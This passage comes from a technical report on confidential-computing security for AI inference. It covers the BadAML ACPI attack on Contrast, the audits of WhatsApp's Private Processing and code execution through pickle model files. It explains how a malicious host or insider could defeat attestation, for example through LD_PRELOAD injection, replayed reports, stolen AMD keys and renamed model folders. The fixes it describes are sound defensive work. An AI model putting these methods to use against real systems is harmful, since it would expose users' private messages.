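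Meyer and colleagues at Edgeless Systems then tested the full attack. Their product, Contrast, runs groups of software containers in CVMs on physical servers, so they could act as the malicious host. They supplied a table through QEMU, and its bytecode overwrote a file in the guest's private memory. They needed no fixed addresses, but they made the target easy to find by planting a large file filled with a known pattern. Otherwise the search would have been hard, because even small changes to the guest shifted the ramdisk's position, and Linux stops an AML loop after about 30 seconds. The test shows that the host can write to private memory, but attacking someone else's CVM would take more work because it would not contain the planted file.

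Edgeless Systems fixed the problem in Contrast 1.18.0. GitLab's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), a copy of the company's advisory dated 26 March, lists every earlier version as affected and gives the flaw a severity of 8.4 out of 10. The advisory describes a generic weakness of CVMs that use ACPI, and auditors found the same weakness in WhatsApp's private AI service. Corgea's copy lists two affected platforms, both of which use SEV-SNP and one of which attaches a GPU to the CVM. It does not list Contrast on TDX.

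### Why the advisory exempts TDX

On SEV-SNP, the firmware collects the host's tables after the processor has finished computing the launch digest, so no policy applied to the processor's report can detect a malicious table.

TDX also measures the initial firmware at launch, but it adds runtime measurement registers (RTMRs), which guest software can extend in the same way as a TPM's registers. The firmware hashes the host's tables into RTMR 0 before the kernel interprets them. Malicious bytecode in the tables therefore runs too late to prevent this measurement and cannot remove it afterwards.

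A TDX guest with an unmodified kernel will execute a malicious table just as an SEV-SNP guest will, even though the table is recorded in RTMR 0. The protection comes from the verifier, which can withhold its data if RTMR 0 contains an unexpected value. If the verifier does not check RTMR 0, TDX offers no more protection against this attack than SEV-SNP, and the advisory's exemption for TDX does not hold.

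| What the verifier checks | Result if the host supplies a malicious table |
|---|---|
| SEV-SNP launch digest | Accepts |
| TDX launch measurement only | Accepts |
| TDX launch measurement, and RTMR 0 against a value computed from reviewed tables | Rejects |
| The same registers, but with an RTMR 0 value copied from a machine that already had the malicious table | Accepts |

These verdicts assume that the kernel lets bytecode reach private memory and that the TDX firmware records the tables. The second assumption depends on how the firmware was built. Intel engineers proposed the recording in January 2023, in a patch they discussed with Biesheuvel (2023) in the mailing-list thread *OvmfPkg/AcpiPlatformDxe*. The patch's description calls for measuring the tables "if possible" so that they can be audited later. The first version of the patch skipped this step and reported success if the firmware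 lacked the measurement function.

EDK II's *TDVF Overview*, the documentation of the open-source firmware for TDX guests, describes two builds. The general build also runs on other virtual machines, makes runtime measurement optional and treats the host's virtual machine software as trusted. The TDX-specific build treats that software as untrusted and makes runtime measurement mandatory. A verifier has to check the firmware's launch measurement as well as RTMR 0, because the launch measurement distinguishes the two builds.

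### Measuring the tables

Intel's security specification for Linux guests lists malicious ACPI input from the host as a threat and gives measurement as the first mitigation. The verifier needs a reference value to compare with the measurement, and this is harder to obtain for ACPI tables than for a kernel. A publisher can release one kernel with one hash for all its customers, but the tables vary with the machine's configuration. A provider that offered five memory sizes, four processor counts and three sets of devices could have 60 legitimate combinations, each with its own tables.

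virtee's *tdx-measure*, an open-source tool, calculates the expected registers for a TDX guest. For RTMR 0 it needs the number of virtual processors, the amount of memory, the firmware file, the ACPI tables and QEMU's instructions for loading and patching those tables. For one Ubuntu release, and only when the firmware starts the kernel directly, the tool can generate the tables itself. Otherwise the user runs a script inside a CVM with the same configuration and extracts them.

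Extraction is risky if the CVM runs on the host under suspicion. The host can supply a malicious table, and the user will compute a reference value that matches it, so every later check will succeed. To avoid this, the user can extract the tables on a trusted machine or read them before approving them. The tool can translate the bytecode into readable form, but a person still has to judge whether it is harmless. Takekoshi and colleagues raise this as a limit of measurement, asking who would audit tables from an untrusted cloud, and how.

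For Contrast, Edgeless Systems considered two ways to check the tables. The verifier could hold a reference value for every permitted variation, or the guest could send the tables themselves for the verifier to analyse. Meyer writes that the first would produce too many values for a user to audit, and the second would make the verifier considerably more complex. The company rejected both to keep attestation simple.

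SEV-SNP has no counterpart to TDX's runtime registers. Meyer reports that AMD's security bulletin on the attack recommends measuring or sanitising the tables and suggests a virtual TPM (a software version of the chip) and COCONUT-SVSM as sources of extra evidence. COCONUT-SVSM is an open-source project that can provide such a TPM within the CVM's protection. In July 2026, Meyer judged it not ready for production and wrote that cloud services generally did not offer it.

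Sanitising means checking the tables before the kernel uses them. Edgeless Systems built a prototype in the guest's firmware that allowed access only to memory regions that legitimate bytecode was observed using, and blocked instructions that load further tables. The company abandoned it because the allowlist needed upkeep and because QEMU's patching instructions could rewrite a table after the check. Measurement has a related weakness, because if the firmware records the tables but not the instructions for patching them, the verifier may approve something other than what the kernel runs. In the 2023 thread, an Intel engineer therefore asked for the measurement to cover the host's input before it is modified or installed.

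### Removing the interface

The simplest way to stop the attack is to build the guest's kernel without ACPI or have its firmware discard the host's tables. Either change completely prevents the guest from executing those tables, and a verifier can use the launch digest to confirm that the change is in place.

Meyer writes that a guest without ACPI can no longer rely on a normal shutdown and fails to recognise multiple processors, devices on the PCI bus and other parts of the machine. Older mechanisms replace only some of these functions. GPUs normally attach through PCI, so a CVM that serves a large model would lose its most important device.

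A publisher can also build fixed tables into the firmware, so that the launch digest covers them and the host cannot choose their contents. Someone still has to review the tables, and the guest cannot use processors or devices missing from them. This could suit a service that runs one image on many identical machines. Edgeless Systems did not consider fixed tables workable for Contrast, which needs to accept whatever devices the host provides.

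### Keeping bytecode out of private memory

The defence that Takekoshi and colleagues tested, and that Edgeless Systems adopted, lets the host's bytecode run but limits the memory it can access. Before each memory access by an AML program, the kernel checks the address in its page table, which records whether each page is private or shared, and allows access only to shared pages. Legitimate AML should rarely need private memory, because it operates devices, and devices use shared memory.

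This sandbox slowed each AML memory access by 14.7% on Linux and 75.8% on Windows in the researchers' tests. They call the slowdown practically negligible because AML programs make few memory accesses, mostly during startup. The Linux version took 396 lines of code. For Windows, whose source code is not public, they wrote a 361-line module and changed five bytes of the existing interpreter to call it.

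In April 2026 Foing proposed a similar change to the main Linux kernel, in the patch *ACPI: block AML access to confidential VM private memory*. It covers both SEV-SNP and TDX, although the two processors mark private pages differently. AMD sets a bit in the page-table entry for a private page, while Intel clears a bit that would mark it as shared. Let e be the entry, and let enc(e) be the same entry after Linux applies the processor's marking for private memory. The patch denies access when

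enc(e) = e

because applying the marking changes nothing if the page is already private. It also denies access when it finds no entry at all.

Linux maintainers do not appear to have merged the patch. Two months after Foing posted it, a public archive of the mailing list showed no replies, and in late July Edgeless Systems was still maintaining its own modified kernel. The publisher of a CVM with a standard Linux kernel therefore has to add this protection.

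In Contrast, a forbidden read returns zero and a forbidden write has no effect, while Foing's patch returns an error. The researchers' original version makes an exception so that AML on Azure can read certain firmware regions. Edgeless Systems removed the exception because Contrast doesn't run on Azure, and Foing's patch doesn't include it either. A version for all Linux users would probably have to allow these reads, or it could block legitimate bytecode on Azure.

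The sandbox leaves the bytecode unmeasured, so the verifier still doesn't know which AML program ran. That matters less once the program can access only shared memory and device ports, which the host already controls. The advisory says the sandbox mitigates the attack completely. This seems right for bytecode that uses the interpreter as designed, but a malicious table could still exploit flaws in the interpreter or in the code that reads the tables. The sandbox also doesn't restrict the other interpreters on an AI server, some of which run code from model files.

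The sandbox is part of the kernel, so a verifier can require it on SEV-SNP without new evidence by accepting only the launch digests of patched versions. As with old boot loaders, the policy has to change as well as the servers. If the policy still lists the digest of an earlier Contrast release, or accepts any launch that Contrast's publisher has signed, a malicious host can start the old kernel and supply its own table.

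## WhatsApp's private AI service: the audit and the redesign

The ACPI weakness in Contrast also affected WhatsApp's private AI service, where it was one of several ways to get past attestation. WhatsApp encrypts messages from phone to phone, so its owner, Meta, cannot read them. But a model that summarises unread messages needs them in plain text, and large models do not run on phones. Meta therefore built Private Processing, which runs the models in CVMs so that even Meta's staff should not be able to see the messages. Two security companies reviewed the source code before launch, and Meta has since published a revised design.

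### From the phone to the model

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe three kinds of CVM, all on AMD processors. An orchestrator receives the request and coordinates the work. A model server writes the summary, and another checks that the summary meets Meta's standards. Both model servers use NVIDIA H100 GPUs. A request travels as follows:

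1. The phone obtains an anonymous credential, which shows that it may use the service without showing whose phone it is.
2. It contacts the service through a relay run by Fastly, a network company, which removes the phone's internet address. Meta should then be unable to steer one person's messages to a particular machine.
3. The orchestrator returns a certificate that contains an attestation report. The phone checks the report and closes the connection if anything is wrong.
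4. If the check succeeds, the phone sends the messages. The orchestrator checks the model servers' attestation in the same way before passing the messages on.

Cloudflare, a network company, keeps a transparency log for Meta and signs each hash that Meta submits. The WhatsApp app accepts a launch digest that comes with this signature, called a log proof, instead of checking the digest against a built-in list, so Meta can release a new CVM image without updating the app. This is a form of signed reference value, but Cloudflare does not approve the images, so its signature shows that Meta has logged the hash but not that anyone has inspected the program.

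When Meta announced the service in April 2025, it promised that any attempt to change the confidentiality guarantee would either stop the system from working or become publicly discoverable. The design therefore doesn't guarantee that malicious code will be kept out. The main adversary is an insider at Meta, who may have administrator rights on the host and physical access to it.

### Two reviews before launch

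Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits, which assigned six consultants for most of February 2025, a total of 12 engineer-weeks. They read code and ran real CVMs with altered host software and disks. They returned in April and May to check Meta's fixes. Trail of Bits made the findings public in April 2026 with *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*. Of the 28 issues it found, Meta resolved 16 before launch and partly resolved 4.

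| Severity | Resolved | Partly resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Low | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Informational | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The consultants found no sign that Meta could see messages during normal processing. Most of their serious findings concern what a malicious insider could have done. They did not test physical attacks or examine Fastly's or Cloudflare's systems.

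Meta hired another security company, NCC Group, which spent 115 person-days on the service in the first half of 2025. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, left one unfixed because of planned development, and accepted the risk of the other four.

### A settings file that could load foreign code

Finding TOB-WAPI-13 is the audit's clearest case of a trusted intermediary. Every CVM of a given type starts from the same image, but each machine needs its own network address, certificates and log proofs. The host supplied these on a virtual disk that no measurement covered, and a script inside the CVM copied a listed set of files from the disk at startup.

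One of the files set environment variables, which are named settings a program receives when it starts, for a small service that exports monitoring data. On Linux, the variable LD_PRELOAD names a library to load into a program before the program's own code runs. By setting it in this file, a malicious host could make the service run code of the host's choosing with full administrator rights inside the CVM.

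The host could deliver the library on the same disk, because the script didn't check what the copied files contained. The foreign code could then replace the main service with a copy that leaked every message. Hess and colleagues found that the CVMs that use GPUs depended on the settings file in the same way.

Every measured component worked as designed. The firmware, kernel and root file system (the disk image that contains the CVM's programs) were unaltered, the launch digest had a valid log proof, and AMD's signature was genuine. But the host had chosen the foreign library, and nothing had verified or recorded its code. The evidence was the same with or without the library, so no change to the phone's policy could have exposed the attack. Unlike the ACPI attack, this one needed no bytecode or memory search, although Hess and colleagues rate the two as equally difficult.

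Meta fixed the problem by restricting the variables the CVM accepts, not by measuring the file. The CVM now accepts only a fixed set of variables, and each value can have at most 50 characters, all of them letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. Because slashes aren't allowed, a value can't contain a full file path. Trail of Bits adds that the CVM explicitly checks for dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

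The phone still cannot verify which settings the host supplied, but, as with the ACPI sandbox, it can verify through the launch digest that the CVM contains the code that restricts them. Trail of Bits states the general rule that a CVM must either measure every piece of data it loads or treat it as potentially hostile. The effectiveness of such a filter depends on how well each permitted setting is reviewed. For example, if one of the permitted variables turned on detailed logging, a harmful value could consist entirely of ordinary letters.

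The copying script also had a flaw, TOB-WAPI-14. It passed file names in a list with one name per line, so a name that contained a line break counted as two files, and the second could end up outside its intended folder. Hess and colleagues rated the flaw informational because, in the version under review, the misplaced file could only reach the top-level folder, where it did no immediate harm. A small later change to the list of files could have made the flaw serious. Meta changed the script to separate names with a character that file names cannot contain, and removed name patterns from the list.

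### ACPI tables tied to the launch digest

The consultants confirmed the ACPI weakness, TOB-WAPI-17, on Meta's CVMs by supplying a table whose bytecode wrote a marker value into the guest's memory.

Meta replaced the CVM's boot loader with one based on Stage0, a minimal boot program from Google's Project Oak. The launch digest now covers the expected hash of the host's tables, and the boot loader checks the tables against that hash. If the host alters a table, the check fails. If the host also alters the expected hash, the launch digest changes and no longer has a log proof.

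This resembles the fixed tables that Edgeless Systems rejected for Contrast, but Meta chooses its own servers and runs only a few kinds of CVM on them. The public log contains the hash of the tables. Meta also keeps the tables and the command that generates them, and Hess and colleagues recommended that it publish both.

### Reports that did not prove which machine was answering

An attacker could also deceive the phone without running foreign code in Meta's CVMs. Three high-severity findings concern attestation reports that an attacker could reuse or forge elsewhere.

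TOB-WAPI-7 concerned the lack of a nonce from the phone in the service's reports, which let the orchestrator present the same certificate and report to any number of phones. An attacker who extracted the certificate's private key just once could install it on an ordinary computer, and phones would accept that computer as a genuine CVM from then on.

The lack of a freshness check made physical attacks much easier. AMD's design does not protect against every attack on a server's memory or power supply, but these attacks are often unreliable and would be hard to repeat unnoticed on a live server. Without the check, an attacker needed to succeed only once and could do so in private. Meta now includes the phone's nonce in each report.

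TOB-WAPI-8 concerns the patch level of AMD's firmware. When AMD fixes flaws in the security processor, it raises the version numbers that appear in the attestation report. But the firmware fills in those numbers itself, so compromised old firmware can report the latest ones. AMD's certificate for the signing key also contains version numbers, and old firmware can neither alter the certificate nor obtain the key for a newer version. The phone checked the numbers in the report but did not compare them with those in the certificate. It now does both, as do the CVMs when they connect to each other. Bakos Lang and colleagues found the same missing comparison.

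In TOB-WAPI-10, the phone checked that an AMD chip had signed the report, but not that the chip belonged to Meta. Keys extracted from compromised AMD chips are freely available online, and according to Hess and colleagues, AMD still issues seven-year certificates for these chips. Someone with such a key can sign a report containing any launch digest without running Meta's image. An insider could therefore extract a key from a chip bought elsewhere, or use a published one, and then redirect traffic inside Meta's network to a machine that held the key, without tampering with a Meta server.

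Meta has only partly resolved this. It records each server's chip identity when the server first joins the service, so it can notice unexpected changes. It also publishes a hash of each chip's certificate in the Cloudflare log. Outsiders can search the log for chips with known compromised keys, but they cannot confirm that a listed chip is undamaged and in a Meta data centre.

Hess and colleagues proposed stronger controls. Meta would inspect each server, seal its case and issue it a certificate. The server would keep the certificate's private key only in working memory and would lose the key if anyone opened the case. Meta replied that the public log gives enough protection for now and that a later design will let outsiders verify hosts cryptographically.

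Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that the phone has another, weaker sign that Meta's systems are involved. The phone encrypts the outer layer of each request with a key held by Meta's gateway, so a connection succeeds only if that gateway takes part. This helps against an outsider with a stolen AMD key, but not against an insider who can redirect traffic behind the gateway.

### Images that the phone should have refused

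Even when a sound report comes from the right machine, the phone has to decide whether the launch digest is acceptable. In the first version, the phone relied too heavily on Cloudflare's signature for this.

Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, each labeled with a namespace. Some were for testing and had few access controls and no monitoring. The phone verified the signature but not the namespace (finding TOB-WAPI-20). An insider could therefore have entered a malicious image in a test log, and phones would have accepted it without researchers seeing it in the main log they watched.

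The app already received enough evidence but its policy was too lenient, so a change to the app was enough to fix the problem. The app now contains a list of permitted namespaces. At first the list did not tie each connection to one type of server, so one of Meta's CVMs could still stand in for another. The third version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), dated 20 October 2026, describes a separate policy for each service, and phones now accept only the namespace of the service's front end.

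Log proofs also had no expiry date (TOB-WAPI-21). Even after Meta fixed a flaw in an image, an insider could still start the old image and present its old proof. Old boot loaders with valid Microsoft signatures cause the same problem. Meta introduced expiry dates for each type of artifact, its term for any component it enters in the log, and set three weeks for CVM images. Hess and colleagues had suggested 24 hours. They rated the issue as informational, while Bakos Lang and colleagues named it among their three most notable findings.

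Correct namespaces and dates are of limited use if nobody can tell what a logged image does. Under TOB-WAPI-18, Hess and colleagues describe how Meta built its images in early 2025. A developer compiled the virtual machine firmware by hand, and the build system fetched the result from internal storage. One engineer could have replaced the firmware without anyone else reviewing the change.

Their example shows how small such a change could be. The firmware is supposed to compare the kernel, the initial ramdisk and the command line with 32-byte hashes. Suppose that an engineer alters it to compare only the first 4 bytes. The service then behaves normally in every ordinary test. But a malicious ramdisk needs to match only 32 bits, which takes about

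2³² ≈ 4.3 billion attempts,

well within reach of an ordinary computer. A full match would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, which is impossible in practice. The altered firmware would have its own launch digest, which Meta would publish in the log along with legitimate changes. From then on, the engineer could change the ramdisk without changing the launch digest.

Meta now builds its images automatically from recorded sources and tracks the version and hash of each open-source dependency. Its own staff can trace an image back to its source code. Outsiders still cannot rebuild an image and check that they get the same hash, so they have to look for backdoors in the compiled programs. Hess and colleagues therefore consider the issue only partly resolved. NCC's reviewers agree that full verification would need open source code and reproducible builds for every artifact.

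### Where the reviews differ

The two companies found several of the same flaws, including the missing expiry dates, the unchecked patch level and the confusion between types of CVM. Both also found that Meta supplied phones with an encryption key for the relay connection. Meta could have recognised individual users by giving each phone a different key. Phones now get the key through Fastly.

Each company also found flaws that were not among the other's main concerns. NCC's reviewers found that the host could attach extra network interfaces to a CVM, through which private data could have leaked. None of Trail of Bits' 28 issues matches this one. Trail of Bits' findings about the settings file and the ACPI tables are not among NCC's three most notable findings. Both teams had the source code and Meta's cooperation, yet their results differed in part, which suggests that a third team would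 have found more. A host can influence a virtual machine in many ways, and a reviewer has to notice each one.

NCC's reviewers considered hardware attacks infeasible as long as the log includes the identities of Meta's chips. Hess and colleagues thought publishing the identities was not enough, since a listed chip may itself be compromised. Their view seems better founded when the adversary is an insider, because Meta alone decides which chips to list.

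### How the current design records what it loads

In the version that Trail of Bits audited, the application was part of the CVM image, so the launch digest covered it indirectly. Models and prompts arrived later, and the CVM checked them against log proofs. But when Trail of Bits altered one of these files, the checking program reported an error and the main service started anyway (TOB-WAPI-23). Meta fixed this, and the service no longer starts after a failed check.

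The October 2026 design separates the application from the rest of the image by putting it in a container, a package with its own files and restricted access to the rest of the system. Meta can update the two parts independently, and a researcher who has studied one doesn't have to study it again when the other changes. But the launch digest no longer covers the application, so the CVM itself now has to check and report what it loads.

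Startup proceeds in layers, according to Meta.

| Layer | What checks it | How the phone learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Boot firmware, kernel, initial ramdisk, command line | AMD's security processor measures them | Launch digest in the signed report |
| Root file system, including the package loader and attestation agent | The initial ramdisk compares it with a built-in hash | Indirectly, through the launch digest |
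| Application container | The package loader | Hash and log proof, supplied by the attestation agent |
| Models, prompts and other data loaded later | Measured software in the CVM, using log proofs | Hash and log proof, supplied by the attestation agent |

The package loader is a program in the root file system that admits software from outside. The host places the container, a list of expected hashes and the log proofs in a shared folder. The loader copies the container into the CVM, hashes it, checks the hash against the list and the proofs, and only then starts the container. It has to copy before it hashes because the host could otherwise swap the file after the check.

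Meta's description is unclear about where the list of expected hashes comes from. In one place the loader reads it from the measured root file system, and in another the host supplies it with the package. If the host supplies it, the list adds little protection, and security depends on the log proof. The proof probably provides most of the protection either way, because Meta allows different versions of the application to run on the same base image.

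The attestation agent, also in the root file system, produces evidence for each new connection:

1. It generates a fresh pair of keys for the connection.
2. It assembles a bundle B, which contains the phone's nonce, AMD's certificates and the log proofs for the CVM and everything loaded later.
3. It asks the security processor for a report that includes hashes of the public key and of B.
4. It puts the report and the bundle into a certificate and sends this to the phone.

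If D is the launch digest and K the public key, the chip in effect signs

(D, H(K), H(B)).

The phone makes the usual checks on the report. It also confirms that B matches its signed hash, and that each required artifact has a current proof from the right namespace and is not on Meta's revocation list.

In the earlier example, the verifier could not distinguish payloads P1 and P2 because the loader L recorded nothing. Here L is the base image, and it does record the payload, so the hash in B changes if Meta replaces the application. If the replacement has no log entry, the loader does not start it, and the phone would reject the connection because there is no proof. The application cannot attest to its own identity, because the agent is a separate program that was running first.

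### Why the loader and agent are critical

The chip's signature covers both D and B, but the security processor computed only D itself, before any software in the CVM ran. For B, it signed a hash that the agent supplied, without examining the files that B describes. The report therefore proves that software with launch digest D supplied B, but whether B is accurate depends on the loader and the agent.

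The phone can check both programs to some extent, because D covers them and researchers can inspect them. They are trusted intermediaries that verify and record their payload, unlike Reloader, which did neither. But if a flaw in the agent lets an attacker influence B, AMD's signature makes the false bundle look genuine.

In an appendix about Meta's plan for containers, Hess and colleagues describe the most serious version of this problem. If a malicious application breaks out of its container and takes control of the CVM, it can hide its presence by requesting reports with false container hashes. They call this a significant change from the design they audited, where the processor's measurement covered the application indirectly.

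A TPM's add-only registers would limit the damage, but SEV-SNP has no equivalent for software that loads after launch. The agent reports the list of artifacts again for each connection, so an attacker who controls the CVM can leave out an entry that appeared in an earlier list.

Hess and colleagues recommended checking log proofs at load time and refusing packages without one, and the current loader does this. Someone who writes an application designed to break out must therefore enter it in the log first, where researchers may find it. The check does not stop an attacker from exploiting a bug to take over a legitimate application while it is running. That attack leaves no log entry, and the reports continue to list the approved version.

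Meta has taken further steps to make a breakout harder. The containers use LXC, a Linux isolation system that Hess and colleagues had judged better than Meta's in-house one. The CVM has no ordinary network interfaces, and traffic passes through a few controlled channels to the host. The loader starts the application once, at boot, and changing the version requires a restart, so the software cannot change between the check and a later report. Trail of Bits reviewed the plan for containers but not the finished code, while NCC's review included the container isolation. Both reviews ended more than a year before the October 2026 version of the white paper.

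The host still sends files to the CVM. One channel closes before the first user connects, but another stays open for files such as new revocation lists. Meta writes that the CVM validates every file before accepting it. These channels now carry the kind of input that the virtual disk carried in the settings-file attack, so the validation code is as important as the loader.

The expiry checks also depended on the host, because the host normally supplies a virtual machine's clock. A malicious host could set the clock back to make an expired image look current to another CVM. The CVM now gets the time from an authenticated network service at boot, then counts forward with a processor timer that the host can't influence. The orchestrator also receives the phone's time and uses the later of the two.

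### What researchers cannot inspect

Meta makes program files and revocation lists available to researchers it considers eligible, but keeps models and system prompts private. The log includes hashes of these private files, so an outsider can see that Meta has replaced a model but cannot examine the new one. Meta says the private files contain no code. It also says it loads models only in a format that holds weights, which is meant to prevent a model file from running code.

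Meta's list of namespaces includes a "runtime kernel cache" for the model server, but Meta does not specify which category it belongs to. Caches of this kind usually hold compiled programs for the GPU. If this one does, it should count as a program that researchers may inspect.

Private models and prompts can affect privacy even if they contain no code. Some features now let a model search the web. The model writes a query based on the user's conversation, and the CVM sends it in plain text to Meta, which forwards it to a search company. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each user request to five queries, and doesn't attach the user's identity. Within those limits, the model and its prompt determine how much of a private conversation leaves the CVM, and outsiders can't inspect either one. Users can see each query and turn web search off.

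### What the log can prove, and when

The log depends on Cloudflare's honesty. Many transparency logs use a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes that lets the operator prove a newer version still contains all the old entries. Meta says in a footnote to its white paper that its log is not of this kind but "a simple log maintained by a third party".

Hess and colleagues explain the consequence in TOB-WAPI-27. Cloudflare signs a series of numbered entries, but nothing connects one entry to the next. It could show one history to a researcher and another to someone who arrives later, and they would have to compare every entry to notice. The consultants suggested a simple remedy, in which each new digest includes the previous one:

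dₙ₊₁ = H(dₙ ‖ Tₙ₊₁)

Here T is the new artifact's entry. This is essentially how a TPM extends a register, and it likewise means that two people who agree on the latest value must agree on everything before it. Meta replied that an attack would require two separate companies to cooperate, and that future versions would rely less on trust in a third party. Bakos Lang and colleagues note that Cloudflare and Fastly have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, so the risk to their reputations is ultimately what deters them from colluding.

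Once someone discovers a bad image, Meta can add it to the revocation list. Meta publishes a new list every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. The phone gets the list from the CVM, which gets it from the host. A malicious host could therefore withhold the new list and keep presenting one signed just before the revocation for up to 24 hours. Even with that delay, the revocation would be far faster than Microsoft's revocation of Reloader.

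Discovering malicious code is likely to take longer than revocation. Hess and colleagues describe Meta's own standard as "eventual transparency", which allows malicious code to run for a time if someone is likely to find it later. A phone sends its messages as soon as it finds a valid log proof, even if no researcher has examined the image. If the image turns out to be malicious, revocation protects later messages but cannot recover those already leaked.

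Meta may also delay releasing an image to researchers, typically by up to 90 days, when it contains a security fix that a supplier wants to keep confidential. With the three-week expiry that Hess and colleagues reported, such an image could go out of use more than two months before outsiders see it. Hess and colleagues recommended that Meta commit to a maximum delay and, during any longer embargo, hire an independent reviewer to examine the image and publish the result. The white paper gives the usual 90-day period but doesn't mention such a reviewer.

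The log does preserve evidence for a later investigation. WhatsApp can record which CVMs handled a user's requests and what their attestation reports contained, so a user could find out afterwards whether a bad image had processed their messages, but this recording is off by default.

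## Model files and scripts that run code

Researchers cannot inspect the models in WhatsApp's service, but according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), the service never loads code privately. Whether a model file contains code depends partly on the program that opens it. A file's hash depends only on its bytes, so it is the same whether a program reads them as numbers or runs them as instructions.

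A program that carries out instructions in a model file or script is a trusted intermediary, much like the kernel that interprets ACPI bytecode from the host. The verifier has approved the interpreter, but the evidence about what it interprets is at best a hash of something labelled as data. AI servers contain several such interpreters, including Python, the language of most model-serving software.

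### Weights stored as programs

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. Some of these instructions call a function named in the file, with arguments that the file supplies. Developers like the format because it can store almost any object, but whoever writes the file can make the loading program call functions of their choice before the model processes any input.

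PyTorch, a widely used library for training and running neural networks, stores weights as pickle files by default and opens them with torch.load. In early 2025, both kinds of model server in WhatsApp's service loaded their weights this way, without PyTorch's restricted mode (finding TOB-WAPI-15). The transparency log included the hashes of the weights, so an insider could not have swapped in an unlogged file, but could have logged a file that contained hidden code. Only reviewers who had signed a confidentiality agreement could read the files' contents. Hess and colleagues point out that recent attacks disguise code in model files and run it only under certain conditions, which makes these files harder to review than source code.

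Every check would have passed in that case. The CVM would have verified the file, the log would have recorded its exact hash, and the phone's policy would have accepted the proof. The error was treating the file as data when deciding who needed to read it. Hess and colleagues nevertheless rated the finding informational and the attack difficult.

### One digest for two folders

A related finding, TOB-WAPI-19, shows how an insider could have gotten such a file past the reviewers. Meta logs each model or set of prompts as a folder. To compute the folder's digest, it hashed each file, sorted the hashes alphabetically by file name, and hashed the result. The file names determined the order but were not hashed themselves.

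Let W be the genuine weights and X a file that contains foreign code. Suppose the server loads any file named model.bin and ignores all others.

| Folder | First file | Second file | What the server loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| As logged | model.bin, containing W | notes.txt, containing X | W |
| As supplied to the CVM | info.txt, containing W | model.bin, containing X | X |

In both folders the file containing W comes first, so both have the digest

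D = H(H(W) ‖ H(X)).

The CVM compares D with the log proof and finds a match. A reviewer of the logged folder sees genuine weights and a file that appears unused, and may not look closely at that file. The insider can only rename files already in the log, not add new contents, and the new names must keep the files in their old order. If the server reads pickle files, renaming is enough to take over the CVM.

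The digest should cover the names as well. With n₁ and n₂ as the two names, Meta could compute

D = H(H(n₁) ‖ H(W) ‖ H(n₂) ‖ H(X)),

and the two folders would have different digests. Hess and colleagues recommended a simpler method with the same effect, which is to pack the folder into a single archive file and hash the archive. They also suggested adding a label for the artifact's purpose, which the CVM would check before using it.

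Meta had not made this change by the end of the fix review, which lists the issue as unresolved, although the same report's executive summary counts it as resolved. Meta replied that private artifacts cannot run code on the CVM, and that its code review and access controls make the attack harder. If private artifacts cannot run code, renaming can no longer give an insider control of the machine, but it can still change what the service does. Hess and colleagues give the example of two prompts, one for summarising long conversations and one for short ones, where renaming a folder puts the prompt for short conversations in place of the one for long conversations.

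### Restricted loading and formats without instructions

PyTorch's weights-only mode still reads pickle files but allows only the types and functions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers and similar simple objects. It has been the default since version 2.6. Hess and colleagues recommended turning it on or upgrading to that version.

The two options were not equally safe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry dated 18 April 2025 in a public database of software flaws, describes a way to run code through torch.load in weights-only mode in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, who discovered the flaw, wrote in an advisory reproduced in Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* that PyTorch's documentation had called this mode safe and that people therefore used it as a precaution. Version 2.6.0 fixed the flaw and made the mode the default, so the flaw affected only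 teams that had turned the mode on themselves in an older version.

The default mode has since had a flaw too. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) reports that in versions before 2.10.0, a crafted file could corrupt memory during weights-only loading and potentially run code. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw at the end of January 2026. Both flaws are typical of defences that keep an interpreter and try to limit what it can do, as the sandbox for ACPI bytecode does.

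Unlike pickle, the safetensors format does not use an interpreter. A safetensors file contains the length of its header, then the header, which lists each array's name, number type, dimensions and position in the file, and then the numbers themselves. Nothing in the format can call a function, so a malicious file would have to exploit a programming error in the code that reads it, and that code is much simpler than a pickle interpreter.

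WhatsApp's service now uses safetensors with vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. Hess and colleagues considered TOB-WAPI-15 resolved once Meta had moved to vLLM because, they said, vLLM does not support loading models from pickle files. That claim is too general, since in January 2025 the vLLM project fixed a flaw, CVE-2025-24357, in which vLLM loaded downloaded PyTorch files through torch.load without the restricted mode. The protection therefore comes more from Meta limiting the server to safetensors than from the choice of server. A verifier can rely on that limit only if it is part of the measured image rather than a setting the host supplies.

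### What a signature on a model adds

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. A model's publisher uses it to sign a manifest that lists every file in the model's folder by path and hash. Someone who downloads the model can then check that the files are complete, unaltered and from the publisher. Because the manifest includes the paths, the renamed folder in the example above would fail the check.

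A model signature is a signed reference value, so an old signature stays valid on an old model. Files in any format can be signed. If a publisher signs a pickle file that contains hidden code, knowingly or not, the signature will verify.

The signature helps a remote verifier only if a measured program on the server checks it and blocks the model from loading when the check fails. That program should also report the manifest's hash as well as the signer's identity.

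### Code and templates that come with a model

Weights are useless without a program that defines how to combine them. Popular model-serving libraries include the code for well-known designs, but a new design may need its own code. Its developers often put that code in Python files in the same online repository as the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library has an option, trust_remote_code, that downloads and runs these files.

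With this option on, a server runs code that was not in its image at launch, so the repository's owner can change that code without changing the launch digest. An operator can avoid this by copying the files into the image, or by having a measured script fetch one exact version and check its hash.

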